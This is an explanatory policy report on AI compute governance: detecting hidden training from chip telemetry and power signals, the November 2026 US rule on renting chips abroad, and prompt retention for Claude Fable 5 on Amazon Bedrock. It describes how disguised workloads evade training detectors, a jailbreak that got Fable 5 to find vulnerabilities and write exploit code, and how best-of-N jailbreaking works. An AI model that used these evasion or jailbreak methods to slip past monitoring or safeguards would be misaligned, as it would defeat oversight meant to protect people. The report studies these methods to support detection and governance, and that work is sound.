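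The first comes closest to what a cloud provider could do with its existing machines. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already produce, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed, sampled once a second. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of chip: 867 of training, 352 of inference and 185 of other work such as scientific computing and cryptocurrency mining. Their classifier was 98.2% accurate at separating training from everything else. It missed about 1% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work, or about 31 of every 1,000 such jobs if that rate held in a real data center. A provider can adjust the balance between these two errors. A regulator searching for secret training might accept more false alarms to miss less of it, while a cloud company would probably prefer fewer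 false alarms to avoid bothering its customers.

The method works partly because training a model on a text takes about three times as much energy as merely processing the text. Training includes the same processing, plus a second step that calculates how to adjust the model's internal numbers and takes about twice as much computing. A customer can spread this energy use out or mix it with other work, but can't avoid it without training less.

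Customers can still try to disguise training as something else. Rahman and Tajdari ran five rounds of inventing disguises and then improving the classifier, each time testing it on kinds of disguise that were new to it. Against the hardest disguises, which they designed with knowledge of how the classifier worked, it caught between 43% and 87%. When the disguised work ran on several chips at once, it caught at least 99.6%. This is encouraging because frontier training always uses many chips, although the largest machines in the experiment had only eight.

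These readings pass through software on the machine. A provider that controls the machine can stop a customer from tampering with them, but a company secretly training on its own chips could forge them. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, instead clamped a sensor around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 downloadable models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, and distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy. They also recorded disguised training 680 times. A classifier trained on other disguises detected at least 99% of three types and 48–88% of the fourth, and an extra rule raised the figure for the fourth to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28–69%. But the results come from one chip, and an inspector would need physical access to every chip that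 needed a sensor.

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) asked whether a single power meter for a whole facility would be enough to detect AI training. During training, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. The rhythm drifts as machines slow down or heat up, so the researchers used a tracking method from sonar and the search for gravitational waves. The method detected at least 96% of training in five-minute observations, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

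A day contains 288 such periods, so an inspector who treated each alarm separately would get about three false alarms a day from an innocent facility. The best of eight disguises hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute periods, but combining a full day's observations still caught at least 87% of the runs disguised this way, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small-scale tests, this disguise also required 93% to 267% more computing to produce an equally good model. All the power data came from a simulation, though, and other machinery with a similar rhythm would also set off the detector.

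*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) explores tests for when an inspector trusts neither the computer nor the chip. They look for signs of activity in how quickly the chip completes calculations and how its memory behaves. Methods for distrusted operators matter most where the provider and the AI developer are the same company. For an ordinary cloud customer, the built-in readings are probably good enough to justify a follow-up question, but not closing an account.

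### What the measurements miss

A large training run is conspicuous, but most people who misuse AI don't need one. They can use a model someone else has trained, which may take very little computing. By a common rule of thumb, a model performs about two operations per parameter (one of its learned numbers) for each token (a word or part of a word) it processes. An attacker who used a model with 100 billion parameters to process 100 million tokens, as much text as several hundred long books, would need about 2 × 10^19 FLOP, or 1/500,000 of the EU's training threshold. One of the chips in the earlier example could do this in about 14 hours at the same utilization.

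Training thresholds don't cover such use. Ansari notes that the EU, US and UK schemes don't address inference, and that extra computing during inference can make up for less training. An ability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers straight away might need only 10^24 in one that makes many attempts at each problem. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* also concedes that some of the most worrying uses, such as weapons development, may not need exceptional amounts of computing.

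Some attacks use more computing power. Goemans and colleagues give the example of searching code for vulnerabilities, where a model does better if it can make many attempts. In principle, a provider could notice the unusual consumption. They doubt it will be unusual enough to stand out, or remain so, and it will stand out less as more honest companies run AI systems around the clock. The start-up's busy chips, for example, would look just like an intruder's. On a model platform, the provider has no chip rental to examine, only the number of tokens each account used.

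Usage records are more helpful after an attack. Once investigators have matched a connection in the victim's logs to an account, the provider can tell them when the rental began and how heavily the chips were used. Heim and colleagues count such investigations among the main purposes of record keeping. An investigator who starts from a known machine and time needs only one account's records, whereas a provider searching for unknown attackers has to examine every customer's.

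### Trade secrets in usage records

A competitor could learn more from the same records than how fast a customer is growing. If a lab runs 10,000 chips at a steady load for 90 days, the provider knows when the project started and how large it is. It can also use the formula to estimate how much training the new model received, which gives a rough idea of how capable the model will be. An early stop suggests a failed run. A change from a steady load to one that follows the working day suggests that the lab has released the model. The volume of data entering the cluster, which providers already meter, is a clue to the size of the training set.

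Finer measurements reveal more. Communication among chips reflects how engineers have divided the model across them, which a lab may regard as a valuable secret. Even the slow rhythm that Kimpson and colleagues track depends on the model's size, the chips' arrangement and how much data the model processes at each step. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that recovered a model's design and parameters from physical signals, and other work that reconstructed users' text from records of which parts of a model were active. Rahman and Tajdari call their once-a-second readings privacy-preserving because they contain no code or data. The readings do keep that content private, but they still expose the timing and scale of a customer's work.

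A monitoring scheme can limit this by collecting no more detail than detection requires. Gargiulo and Kulp sampled the current ten million times a second, but their classifier did nearly as well when they kept only one sample in 256. The facility meter in the simulation needed only two readings a second. A provider could also delete the raw readings once the classifier produces a result, but an investigator could then not recheck a disputed case.

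Heim and colleagues point out that privacy rules such as the General Data Protection Regulation protect individuals and place fewer limits on data about companies, which they think makes oversight of large AI developers simpler. It also means that developers must rely mainly on contracts, trade-secret law and the provider's own controls to protect their usage records. Heim and colleagues also suggest giving governments anonymous totals to inform policy, but so few customers operate at this scale that removing the names may hide little. If a region has only one customer with 10,000 chips, the regional total is close to that customer's private figure.

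## The November 2026 US rule on renting advanced chips abroad

In October 2022 the United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to Chinese companies. A Chinese company that couldn't buy the chips could still rent them from a data center in a third country and use them over the internet.

This gap came from how the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, understood the word "export". The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) reports that the bureau concluded in January 2009 that its rules did not cover supplying computing power through a cloud, and reaffirmed this in 2014. Letting an engineer in Shanghai run a program on a chip in Malaysia was therefore not an export, although sending the chip to Shanghai was. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means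 for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) adds that Chinese firms could generally use chips inside the United States this way too. A brief from the think tank IAPS, *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, cites reports that China might rent the equivalent of 670,000 H100s, which would add about 60% to its supply of advanced AI computing in 2026.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. It is an interim final rule, so it binds companies immediately, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the Commerce Department relied on a 2018 export-control law to skip the usual notice, which the 2024 proposal to identify cloud customers had gone through.

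### Which data centers and customers it covers

The rule controls renting indirectly, through the chips. A company needs a license to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data center that provides a large amount of computing power to certain foreign companies. Those are companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or in "Country Group D:5", the countries under a US arms embargo. The rule therefore covers the Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company, but not the Shanghai office of a German one. Johnson counts more than 20 countries in Group D:5, including China, Iran and North Korea. Hong Kong counts as part of China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

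An operator may also need a license after the chips have arrived. If a data center in Thailand starts with local customers and later rents enough of its chips to a Chinese company, the change of use requires a license. Morrison Foerster note that this applies even if the operator took no part in the original sale, and that the control still covers chips built into foreign-made servers.

Data centers that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a license to continue. Otherwise they may "face future export restrictions". The bureau will decide applications case by case, so the rule is not a ban. The bureau already applies the same standard to some direct sales. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended its presumption that it would refuse licenses to ship certain chips to China and Macau.

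A second part of the rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the government sees a high risk that someone will divert them. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt from this part if the exporter files reports. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly. The exemption does not cover the first part, so an American cloud provider could ship chips to its own data center in Malaysia without the second license but would still need the first to rent enough of them to a Chinese company.

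The rule also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era plan to license exports of advanced chips worldwide, which the government never enforced.

### The threshold in chips

The rule applies above 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure of a chip's maximum speed that US export controls already use. The formula is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of trillions of multiply-and-add steps that a chip can perform each second. Manufacturers count each step as two operations, so multiplying MacTOPS by 2 gives the speed on the data sheet. The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies. Chips usually work about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so multiplying by the bit length puts the two speeds on a similar scale. If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the highest score counts.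 The formula uses the ordinary "dense" speed, not the faster speed that manufacturers often advertise for "sparse" data, in which the chip can skip many zeros.

For the H100, using the 16-bit speed from the earlier training example, this gives:

989 × 16 = 15,824

A data center would need 759 of these chips to exceed 12,000,000. Nvidia's published specifications for newer chips give lower numbers.

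| Nvidia chip | Peak speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 at 16 bits | 15,824 | 759 |
| B200 | about 4,500 at 8 bits | about 36,000 | about 334 |
| B300, in its fastest version | about 15,000 at 4 bits | about 60,000 | about 201 |

Nvidia sells the B300 in racks of 72, so three racks would be enough to reach the rule's threshold. This is far below the scale of frontier training. At 40% utilization, 759 H100s would need just over a year to perform 10^25 operations, the EU threshold. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it aims to prevent both the training and the running of advanced models, and the rule's low threshold makes more sense as a way to prevent running them.

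The threshold applies to the computing power customers can access, whether or not they use it. An operator can therefore calculate this amount from a list of allocated chips, without measuring power use or estimating utilization. This method is less intrusive than counting operations, and its results are harder to dispute.

It is less clear whose chips to add together. Wiley says the limit applies to computing power for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster write of "companies". The difference would matter to small customers. The start-up's 64 H100s come to about 1 million TPP. If it were Chinese, it would be far below the limit on its own, but twelve such start-ups in one building would exceed it together. Morrison Foerster suggest operators consider separating the computing power they provide to these customers from everyone else's, which implies that the customers count as a group.

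Chips in different buildings also count together if the data centers are "linked", which Morrison Foerster explain means networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Without this provision, an operator could stay under the limit by putting 700 H100s in each of several neighbouring buildings. A customer could still try renting from unconnected operators, but would need more than 880 separate sites to obtain 670,000 H100s. Splitting is more practical for a project that needs a few thousand chips. It's also debatable whether two distant sites training one model together would operate as a unified whole. Morrison Foerster advise companies to comment to the bureau on the threshold and the rules for adding up chips.

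### What an operator has to find out

To comply, an operator first needs to know where each large customer and its ultimate parent are headquartered. Company registers, annual reports and the customer's own declarations can usually settle this. But the Bureau of Industry and Security also expects data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to look for any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in the listed countries, which goes further than the license test. A Chinese investor's 10% stake in a Singapore company doesn't normally make the company a Chinese subsidiary, but the operator would still have to identify the stake and consider what it meant.

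The operator then has to ask whether the customer is renting for someone else, because the rule covers indirect access and computing power provided "to or for" a listed company. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) describes a New York Times report that a firm called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for the Chinese technology company Alibaba at a data center owned by the YTL group in Johor, Malaysia. Here, as with a reseller, the data center owner's records might name only the intermediary. A register would show who owned the intermediary, but not whose programs it was running.

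The standard for all this is "knowledge", which in US export law includes awareness that something is highly probable. Officials can infer that awareness if a company deliberately avoids the facts, so an operator can't protect itself by not asking questions. But an operator that made reasonable inquiries, received plausible documents and saw no warning signs would have a decent defence if the customer turned out to be lying.

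Chip exporters are subject to the same standard, so they have reason to ask data centers for customer lists, as Nvidia has done. The rule can therefore spread commercially sensitive information among companies, even though it sends little information directly to the US government.

Before the rule appeared, Latham & Watkins wrote about remote-access controls and suggested that providers consider screening IP addresses and logging who uses their machines. These records would help an investigator find a hidden Chinese user, but an address in Shanghai is weak evidence by itself because it could belong to a German company's local office. An engineer in Beijing could also appear to be in Singapore by connecting through a server there.

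#### The recommender exemption

The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as software that chooses products for online shoppers or videos for social media users. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasons that these do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption is sensible in principle, since these systems need a lot of computing power and have little obvious military use.

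It is also much harder to check than ownership, because it depends on what the customer does with the chips. Alibaba, for example, runs online shops and develops general-purpose AI models. A company like this could rent 5,000 chips for product recommendations and switch them overnight to training a language model, without changing its documents or the number of chips.

Workload classification might help a little, but the classifiers in the 2026 experiments mainly separated training from other work, and companies train recommenders too. Many recommenders repeatedly look up entries in huge tables of users and products, which may produce a distinctive pattern of memory use, but some newer ones have much the same design as language models. An operator would need a test built to tell recommenders from language models, and a customer seeking a valuable exemption would have a reason to defeat it.

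The surest way to check a customer's system is to look at its code and data, which for a recommendation system may include millions of people's shopping or viewing histories. The knowledge standard probably doesn't require this. An operator could accept a written declaration, ask what the system is for, and follow up if something didn't fit, for example if a small retailer rented thousands of chips. A nervous operator might still demand more access than the law requires, or turn the customer away. Confidential computing might eventually let operators avoid this choice, but an operator with a February 2027 deadline can't realistically wait for it.

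### Enforcement and the dispute over earlier rentals

The bureau depends heavily on foreign operators and governments to enforce the rule. It can't see from Washington how a data center in Johor is being used, and the operator, who has the records, may earn a lot from the customer. The rule therefore puts pressure on governments as well as companies. If a country tolerates evasion, the Commerce Department may restrict imports from it, require more chip licenses or downgrade its status in the export-control system. The department may also put the people and companies involved on the Entity List, a US trade blacklist.

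Two days after the announcement, CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reported the government's position. By 24 November, according to Tan, officials were preparing an advisory for operators. Malaysia has strong reasons to cooperate, since CNA puts investment in its data centers at nearly $100 billion since 2021. Even with an advisory, local officials would still need to find the intermediaries.

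It is uncertain how strictly the United States will enforce the rule. The bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributed the rule's text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who had never before seen the bureau issue a rule it hadn't written. The agency responsible for enforcement thus publicly distanced itself from the text, which is a discouraging sign. In December 2026, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* considered two futures for US technology controls, a transactional approach to China and robust enforcement, and judged a middle path more likely than either.

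Lawyers also disagree with the government about what was legal before the rule. Morrison Foerster says the rule's text contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier deployments that Chinese companies used remotely. Wiley says flatly that US export controls did not previously bar data centers from providing such access.

The argument may depend on whom an exporter was supplying. The bureau maintains that companies already needed a license to export advanced chips "for" a company headquartered in one of the listed countries. If a seller shipped 5,000 chips to a data center in Malaysia knowing that a Chinese company would rent all of them, the government could argue that the shipment was for that company. The seller could reply that the data center bought and kept the chips, and that the bureau's published opinions had treated renting computing power as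 a service rather than an export. The seller's case seems stronger for a general-purpose data center that later took on a Chinese customer than for one built for a single Chinese tenant.

The dispute could make operators less willing to cooperate. To get a license by February, an operator would presumably have to tell the bureau which Chinese companies it served and how much computing power they had. If the bureau decided that earlier rentals were unlawful, the application could become evidence against the operator or its supplier. Some operators may prefer to end the contracts quietly, leaving investigators with less information about who used the chips. A promise not to use license applications to penalise past rentals would reduce that incentive, but it would also protect anyone who had knowingly helped to evade the controls.

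### The Remote Access Security Act

The *Remote Access Security Act*, a bill before Congress, would take a more direct approach by letting the Commerce Department control remote access under the 2018 export-control law, which already covers exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22.

The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use, over a network, of an item under US jurisdiction that is physically somewhere else. The Secretary of Commerce would first have to determine that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The definition covers both deliberate and negligent access, although the bill does not lower the standard of intent for criminal liability. The bill contains no computing threshold or list of banned customers. The bureau would have to write those rules and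 keep the relevant congressional committees informed.

The act would give controls on renting a stronger legal basis by letting the bureau regulate remote access itself. The November rule has to treat a change of use as a controlled transfer, because the chips don't move when a data center abroad takes on a Chinese customer. Senator Dave McCormick, a sponsor of the Senate version of the act, said before the rule appeared that the bureau had no authority to require a license for remote access. A company challenging the rule in court could quote his statement against the government.

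The House bill would also extend to chips in the United States. The November rule requires a license only for exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, so it doesn't seem to cover an American data center that buys its chips domestically and rents them to a Chinese company. Under the bill, the bureau could require a license for that rental.

The Senate version is narrower. According to IAPS, it would cover only people and organisations connected to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, and only infrastructure services. IAPS recommends adding managed platforms, because a company could otherwise train the same model through a service that runs the machines for it. The House version appears to cover finished software as well, which could let the government control access to hosted AI models.

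IAPS describes how unclear current law is on this point. In 2026 the Secretary of Commerce sent Anthropic a letter saying that it needed a license to export its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to foreign nationals anywhere. The letter did not make clear whether letting a foreigner use a model online, without sending out its weights, counted as an export. Anthropic shut off access to the models, presumably because it thought such use did count. If the House text became law and the bureau used it this way, a model platform might have to establish the nationality of everyone who writes a prompt, including people it can't see, such as the start-up's users.

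The Senate is unlikely to settle the matter before the end of 2026. An earlier version of the bill passed the House in September 2024 but stalled in the Senate. The current version was awaiting action in the Senate Banking Committee when Latham & Watkins wrote in March 2026, and a later IAPS brief still recommended changes for the committee to make. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and supporters would have to reintroduce it. PYMNTS's *Warren Poised to Lead Senate Banking as FinTechs Weigh Launch Risks* (2026) expects the Democrat Elizabeth Warren to chair the committee after her party won both chambers in November. The change of party may matter less than usual because each version of the bill has had sponsors or votes from both parties.

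## Prompt retention and human review for Claude Fable 5 on Amazon Bedrock

A cloud provider can count the chips a customer uses and check who owns that customer without seeing any prompts. On a model platform, it can also store prompts and let employees read them. Amazon Web Services (AWS) used to promise that it did neither on Bedrock, but in June 2026 it made an exception for Claude Fable 5, a new model from Anthropic.

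The April 2026 version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* described the company's checks as fully automated. Classifiers looked for harmful content in prompts and outputs, but no person could see them. AWS didn't store them or share them with model developers, who could receive only anonymised statistics from the classifiers. AWS's *Data protection* described a technical arrangement that supported this promise. A developer such as Anthropic delivered its model to AWS, which copied it into accounts that the developer couldn't access.

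AWS began changing its terms shortly before Fable 5's release. The June 1 version let Bedrock store prompts and outputs for up to 30 days to detect violations, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks companies' terms. On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 alongside Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards for a small group of approved partners. ConductAtlas found a new clause in that day's terms requiring users of certain Anthropic models to consent to the transfer of their content and its metadata to Anthropic.

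AWS said in its launch announcement that customers had to choose a setting called `provider_data_share` before using Fable 5. The setting let AWS keep their prompts and outputs and share them with Anthropic, which required 30 days of retention and human review. AWS also warned customers that "your data will leave AWS's data and security boundary".

### Withdrawal and return

Customers had access to Claude Fable 5 for three days. Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* reports that calls to Washington directly preceded the Commerce Secretary's letter about foreign nationals, which Anthropic received on June 12. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company shut off both models for everyone because it could not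 reliably verify nationality in real time. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* reports that Anthropic also asked AWS to revoke access on Bedrock.

Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. It nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on July 1, when the model also returned to Bedrock. *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), by Classmethod, a Japanese reseller of Anthropic's services, records a successful request that afternoon.

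The sharing requirement came back with the model and lasted through the summer. ConductAtlas shows that the transfer clause was still in the terms dated August 20 and that AWS removed it on September 1. AWS launched Fable 5.1 at the same time and said that Amazon's own staff would do the human review inside AWS's systems, without sharing prompts with Anthropic. Without that statement, the deletion could have meant that AWS no longer needed consent to share. AWS gave no reason for the change, although customers had complained loudly about the earlier arrangement.

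### How the retention settings work

AWS's *Data retention*, in its October 2026 version, describes four settings. From the strictest to the most permissive, they are:

| Setting | What the customer permits |
|---|---|
| `none` | Zero data retention: AWS stores no prompts or outputs |
| `default` | The model's own policy applies. AWS may store data for safety checks, but the developer doesn't receive it |
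| `aws_review` | AWS may store prompts and outputs, and its staff may read them if the developer requires human review |
| `provider_data_share` | Formerly, sharing with the developer. AWS still accepts this setting but now handles data as it does under `aws_review` |

Each model has a minimum setting, which for Fable 5 and 5.1 is `aws_review`. Bedrock processes a request if the customer's setting is at least that permissive. If the customer's setting is stricter, Bedrock returns an error instead of loosening it.

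A permissive setting lets AWS store data, but doesn't make it do so for every model. Claude Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model, works under `none`, so AWS stores nothing a customer sends to that model, even if the customer has chosen `aws_review` to use Fable 5.

Customers can choose a setting for a single project or for their whole account in one of AWS's geographic regions. Bedrock uses the project's setting if there is one, then the account's, and finally the model's default. Suppose the six-person start-up wants Fable 5 to examine one client's code but wants no other prompts stored. It could set its account in Ireland to `none` and create a project there set to `aws_review`. Requests to Fable 5 would then work from that project but fail from anywhere else in the account.

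This works only through the newer of Bedrock's two main interfaces, because the older one doesn't support projects. A customer using the older interface has to permit review for its whole account in that region. The account setting doesn't carry over between regions, which probably explains why, on July 1, Bedrock accepted a request that Classmethod's tester made through Virginia but rejected one made through Tokyo because of the retention setting.

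A large company can use a central policy to stop its staff from loosening the settings. One such policy allows only `none`, and another allows storage but forbids human review. Fable 5 is unavailable under either policy unless AWS and Anthropic have approved an exemption for the account.

AWS may store the data in a different region from the one where the customer chooses the setting. Bedrock can route requests to other regions with spare capacity, and it keeps the prompts and outputs in the region that processed them. At launch, AWS offered Fable 5.1 with routing either within the United States or worldwide, so European customers apparently couldn't limit storage to Europe at that time.

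### What AWS stores and who can read it

AWS stores all prompts and outputs from Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days. According to the November 2026 version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, automated systems search them for abuse after the model has answered, and an AWS employee may read whatever a classifier flags. The October version of *Data retention* says AWS may review data from any request. The narrower account is probably right, because it is more recent and matches the service terms, which provide for review after AWS detects a potential violation. But customers with sensitive prompts have good reason to ask AWS whether it also reviews data that hasn't been flagged.

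The start-up's prompts look much like an intruder's, so they would probably be selected for human review. They contain code owned by the start-up's clients, who have no Bedrock account and can't choose a retention setting. If AWS selects prompts with classifiers as cautious as the one Anthropic added in June, its reviewers will see a lot of legitimate security work.

AWS describes the reviewers only as Amazon personnel. On its two pages, AWS doesn't specify how many employees can read prompts, how it records their access or whether customers find out about it. More generally, AWS forbids its staff to access customer data remotely unless the customer asks, the law requires it or they need to prevent fraud and abuse. Reading flagged prompts falls under the last exception.

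Anthropic gives more detail about the data it holds itself. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that none of its staff can read stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can read them through a controlled process, for example after an automated system flags something, and each access goes into a log that the reviewers can't alter. These rules also cover Claude Platform on AWS, a separate service that Anthropic operates and AWS bills for. AWS customers using the same model can therefore have their prompts reviewed by different companies, depending on which service they use.

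Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets a minimum retention period of 30 days, while AWS gives 30 days as the maximum. Anthropic then deletes the data unless it is part of a safety investigation or the law requires the company to keep it. AWS's terms also allow longer storage when the law requires it.

The stored record may still be incomplete. When Fable 5's safeguards block a request, Opus 4.8 can answer it. The June version of AWS's *Data retention* said AWS wouldn't retain such an answer, because the rules for Opus 4.8 applied. Requests about hacking are among the most likely to trigger this switch. An investigator might therefore find a suspect's request to Fable 5 but not Opus 4.8's answer.

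Some information about customers may still reach Anthropic. In June, AWS added terms that let it share metadata from certain Anthropic products' requests with Anthropic, so that Anthropic can track how those products are used. The programming tool Claude Code is one of them. ConductAtlas advises customers to check whether this metadata contains personal data.

### OpenAI's models and the other clouds

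For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, AWS stores only the prompts and outputs that a classifier flags. It keeps them for up to 30 days for automated checks. Unlike with Fable 5, the policy doesn't provide for human review. Eligible customers can ask for zero data retention, and AWS exempts four of OpenAI's downloadable models from this storage. For every model on Bedrock, AWS reserves the right to store and review images that appear to show child sexual abuse.

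Storing only flagged prompts exposes the prompts of far fewer honest customers. But when a classifier misses an attack, the prompts aren't there for AWS to search later, even if someone has since recognised the technique. With Fable 5, AWS can search past prompts for up to 30 days.

In July 2025, Microsoft described a more gradual process for OpenAI models on its own platform. Classifiers rated harmful content by type and severity. Another system then checked for patterns, such as repeated attempts to get around the safeguards. Microsoft could send suspicious prompts and outputs to an AI model for review, and the monitoring system didn't store the prompts and outputs reviewed this way. If the automated review was unavailable or its result was too uncertain, an employee might read them instead.

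Microsoft's reviewers had to use specially secured computers and get a manager's approval for access. Reviewers for services in the European Economic Area were also based there. When Microsoft confirmed abuse, it emailed the customer. It usually gave the customer a chance to explain or fix the problem, except in severe or repeated cases. AWS may also ask a customer for an explanation, and may suspend a customer who doesn't reply.

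Customers with very sensitive data could apply to Microsoft for "modified abuse monitoring", which meant no human review. Microsoft warned that this might make detection less accurate, but did not say by how much. The reviewers' job was to settle cases that confused the automated system, such as the start-up's prompts. Without a reviewer, Microsoft might wrongly suspect the start-up or miss an attacker sending similar requests.

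Anthropic's own retention rule applies to its models on both Microsoft's and Google's platforms. On Google's platform, customers must turn retention on, and the stored data stays in Google's cloud. On Microsoft's, a customer with zero data retention has to create a separate subscription for these models. Anthropic's guidance doesn't specify where Microsoft customers' data goes.

Opting out is therefore harder with Fable 5 than with OpenAI's models. Most customers who won't accept storage have to use an older model. The main exception is that eligible companies can use Fable 5 on Bedrock with zero data retention until December 31, 2026, while AWS and Anthropic introduce Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. These safeguards let customers hold the stored data themselves.

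### Why Anthropic wants to keep prompts

Anthropic applies the 30-day rule to what it calls covered models, which it considers substantially more capable than earlier ones and more dangerous if misused. It classified Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as covered models on June 9, their 5.1 versions on August 31 and their 5.2 versions on November 9. The rule applies wherever customers use these models. Anthropic's consumer apps already stored conversations, so the change affected organisations that had used its models without retention.

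The company's argument is that some attacks are visible only across many requests. It gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will get past the safeguards. If each variation had an independent 1% chance of working, 300 attempts would succeed at least once about 95% of the time:

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

A classifier that examines each prompt separately might not flag any of them, even when comparing them would show that someone is repeatedly trying the same thing.

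Best-of-N jailbreaking is a fairly weak reason for storing everything for 30 days, though. An attacker would normally send the variations close together, so a much shorter period might be enough. Classifiers might also flag many of the failed attempts, and a provider could store only those.

Anthropic's argument is stronger for slow attacks made up of ordinary tasks. An extortionist might ask the model to organise a list of companies on Monday, fix a file-copying program on Thursday and write a polite payment demand two weeks later. Each request could come from an honest office worker. Anthropic says its classifiers can detect patterns such as data extortion and state-sponsored espionage only by analysing many requests together.

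Stored prompts also help after someone discovers a new way around the safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company doesn't think any developer can currently prevent every jailbreak. It therefore tries to make jailbreaks narrow or expensive, and to detect and stop those that succeed. Anthropic acknowledges that the retention rule "carries real costs for us with customers", but says the data lets it study jailbreaks and limit the damage.

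This is a sensible approach if no safeguard is perfect, but Anthropic hasn't said in its retention guidance how many attacks the rule has caught. Those figures would help show whether keeping prompts for 30 days is better than keeping them for seven, or whether storing all prompts catches many more attacks than storing only flagged ones. The limit also affects outside investigators, because if a hospital discovers six weeks after an intrusion that the attacker used Fable 5, the provider will probably have deleted the prompts unless its systems had already flagged them.

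### Customers' objections

Chris Farris of Securosis, a security research firm, accused AWS of breaking the promise that had made Bedrock valuable. Many regulated companies had chosen Bedrock because they could use a developer's model without giving the developer their data. InfoQ reported similar complaints from customers on Reddit. One in Germany called the requirement a deal breaker. Another, who handled health data under a US privacy contract with AWS, asked whether Anthropic would offer one too.

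In AWS's defence, it didn't change the rules for older models, and customers had to permit retention before they could use Fable 5. Companies could refuse and keep their existing protection, but they would lose access to the strongest model on the platform. Anthropic had also said that future models of similar ability would carry the same requirement, so refusing could leave a company further behind its competitors over time.

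Farris also objected to how AWS introduced the setting. AWS gave security teams no advance notice, and anyone with a suitable access key could permit sharing for a whole account with one command. AWS recorded the command under a different label from ordinary Bedrock activity, so existing monitoring tools could miss it. A central policy could block such changes, but Farris says AWS hadn't published instructions for it when the model launched. These are reasonable complaints about a setting with legal consequences, and AWS could have avoided most of them by publishing the controls a few weeks earlier.

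The two companies also gave different accounts of where the data went. AWS said in its launch announcement that the data would leave AWS's boundary. According to Farris, Anthropic's support article said that data from Bedrock would stay in the customer's AWS environment. In another June notice, AWS (2026) told customers that Bedrock "keeps your data within AWS infrastructure". Farris suggests that the accounts could be compatible if AWS stored the prompts and Anthropic's reviewers read them there. This arrangement would still have mattered to customers, because they had wanted to keep Anthropic from reading their prompts wherever AWS stored them.

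None of these documents shows whether Anthropic's staff read any prompts from Bedrock. The terms allowed them to from June until the end of August, but the model was unavailable for 19 days of that period. A customer that needed to tell its own clients who had seen their data couldn't have found this out from the published policies.

Farris still worried about government access. Anthropic is an American company that works with the US government, and under the CLOUD Act American authorities can demand data that US companies hold abroad. He doubted that Anthropic would resist pressure from the defense department. His doubt is speculation about one company, but the general concern is sound, because a provider that stores every prompt for 30 days has a month of past conversations that the government can demand.

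### Whether review by AWS is safer

Moving the review to AWS lowers the risk of abuse somewhat, because one fewer company can read the data. AWS's systems have to process the prompts anyway, so sharing the prompts with Anthropic's reviewers added another group of employees who might misuse them and another set of access controls that might fail. The change also simplifies contracts. A hospital that already has a privacy agreement with AWS may not need one with Anthropic, although it should check that its agreement allows AWS staff to read flagged prompts.

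Much of the risk has only moved from Anthropic to AWS. AWS still stores all the prompts that Anthropic wanted stored, so thieves can still try to steal them. The US government can demand them from AWS as easily as from Anthropic. European customers who worried about American law have gained very little, since AWS is an American company too.

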